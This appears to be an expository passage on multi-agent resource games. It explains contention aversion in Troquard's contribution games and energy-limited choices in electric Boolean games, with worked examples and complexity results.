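In these games, two agents can both meet their goals with the same resource, such as a single loaf of bread. Troquard (2024), in *Existence and Verification of Nash Equilibria in Non-Cooperative Contribution Games*, studies agents who object to this. Resources are plain bundles with no processes, and all agents are parsimonious. A pool of resources is contentious if it has enough for each of several agents separately but not for all of them together.

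The main example is a cooking party. The host brings a bottle with four glasses of wine and wants two glasses. Bruno brings three portions of rice and Carmen brings two onions. Bruno and Carmen each want a risotto, which takes a portion of rice, an onion and a glass of wine. If agents tolerate contention, there is an equilibrium in which Bruno contributes one portion of rice and Carmen one onion, making a single risotto that both count as theirs. If they are averse to contention, that equilibrium disappears and another appears in which they contribute enough for two risottos. In both cases there is also an equilibrium where only the host contributes.

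Then Edward arrives with nothing and wants three glasses. If the host opens the bottle, the two of them need five glasses, but there are only four. If the agents are contention-averse, the only equilibrium is now for nobody to contribute anything.

Troquard distinguishes two kinds of aversion to contention. Publicly averse agents object to any contention in the pool, while privately averse agents object only to contention over a resource they want. Suppose agent 1 wants A and owns a bundle of one A and one B, plus a separate B. Two other agents each want B and own nothing. If agent 1 is privately averse, it contributes only the bundle, because it does not want B. If it is publicly averse, it also contributes the separate B, so that both other agents can have one.

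| Attitude | Checking an equilibrium | The same, if agents own only single units |
|---|---|---|
| tolerant | PTIME | PTIME |
| publicly averse | coNP-complete | PTIME |
| privately averse | coNP-complete | PTIME |

Checking is easy for tolerant agents because adding resources never makes a pool worse for them. Adding resources can make a pool worse for averse agents. For example, if two agents each want one A, there is no contention when the pool is empty or has two A's, but there is when it has one.

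The coNP-hardness proof relies on bundles that contain something the agent would rather leave out. It turns a logical formula with three literals per clause into a game in which agent 1 needs one token for every clause. Each clause token comes tied to one of the clause's literals. If agent 1 contributes both a variable and its negation, the pool contains the bundles of three other agents, each of which also includes every clause token. Four agents then claim each clause token, but there are at most three copies of it. Contributing can therefore benefit agent 1 only if it can pick one literal from each clause without contradicting itself, which means that the formula is satisfiable.

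If agents own only single units, an algorithm can add exactly what is missing. It first supplies the units an agent lacks, then the units needed to end any contention this causes, and repeats until the contention is gone or that agent's bag runs out.

Publicly averse agents with single units also always have an equilibrium. They reach one in polynomial time if they start from an empty pool and take turns making the smallest worthwhile contribution. This equilibrium may be a poor one. For example, if two agents each own one A and each want one A, neither will contribute first because a single A in the pool would be contentious, and the pool stays empty. Tolerant and privately averse agents may have no equilibrium, even with single units.

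Troquard conjectured that publicly averse agents would reach an equilibrium from any starting pool, but later published a counterexample. In it, agent 1 owns A and B and wants one of each, agent 2 owns two A's and wants both, and agent 3 owns one B and wants two. If agent 1 starts by contributing A and the others contribute everything, seven successive improvements can return the agents to their starting contributions.

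### Choices that need battery power

*Electric Boolean games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2015) represents each agent's resources as a single number, its battery charge. Each agent controls some true-or-false variables, and its goal is a formula over all agents' variables. Setting a variable uses a certain amount of energy, and an agent's choices cannot use more energy in total than its battery holds. Agents do not care how much energy they use.

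A shortage of resources can create an equilibrium, as it does for careful agents in games on graphs. In one example, two agents each have one unit of energy, and setting a variable to true uses two. Both variables must therefore be false, and this outcome is an equilibrium, although agents without energy limits would deviate from it.

In another example, three agents control one variable each, and setting a variable to false uses two units of a resource. With one unit each, all three variables must stay true, and no agent reaches its goal. If a designer gives all three units to agent 1, it sets its variable to false, and agents 1 and 2 both reach their goals. All three would succeed if every variable were false, but that uses six units, so no redistribution of the three available units can achieve it.

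Energy is divisible here, so the designer can redistribute it in infinitely many ways. Since each choice uses a whole number of units, it is enough to consider multiples of 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Whole units are not enough. For example, if three agents share two units and the designer wants no agent to have enough energy for a choice that uses one unit, the designer can give each agent two thirds of a unit.

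In these games, unlike those based on linear logic, it is easy to check whether an outcome meets a goal. The difficulty comes from the number of choices, which is about a million for an agent with 20 variables. According to Troquard's 2017 survey of related results, checking an equilibrium in a Boolean game without energy is coNP-complete. With energy, rational elimination is NP-complete, and rational construction is coNP-hard and solvable in polynomial time with an NP solver.

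Harrenstein and colleagues also study a repeated version of such a game, in which agents have temporal logic goals, battery charge carries over between rounds, and some choices may recharge a battery. Oualhadj and Troquard (2016) proved that checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete in this version, as it is without energy limits.

Unlimited play therefore does not by itself make a problem undecidable. When the strategies are part of the input, the intended play is already fixed, and it remains only to check whether an agent could do better by changing its strategy. With two shared resources, the undecidable problem is finding the play.
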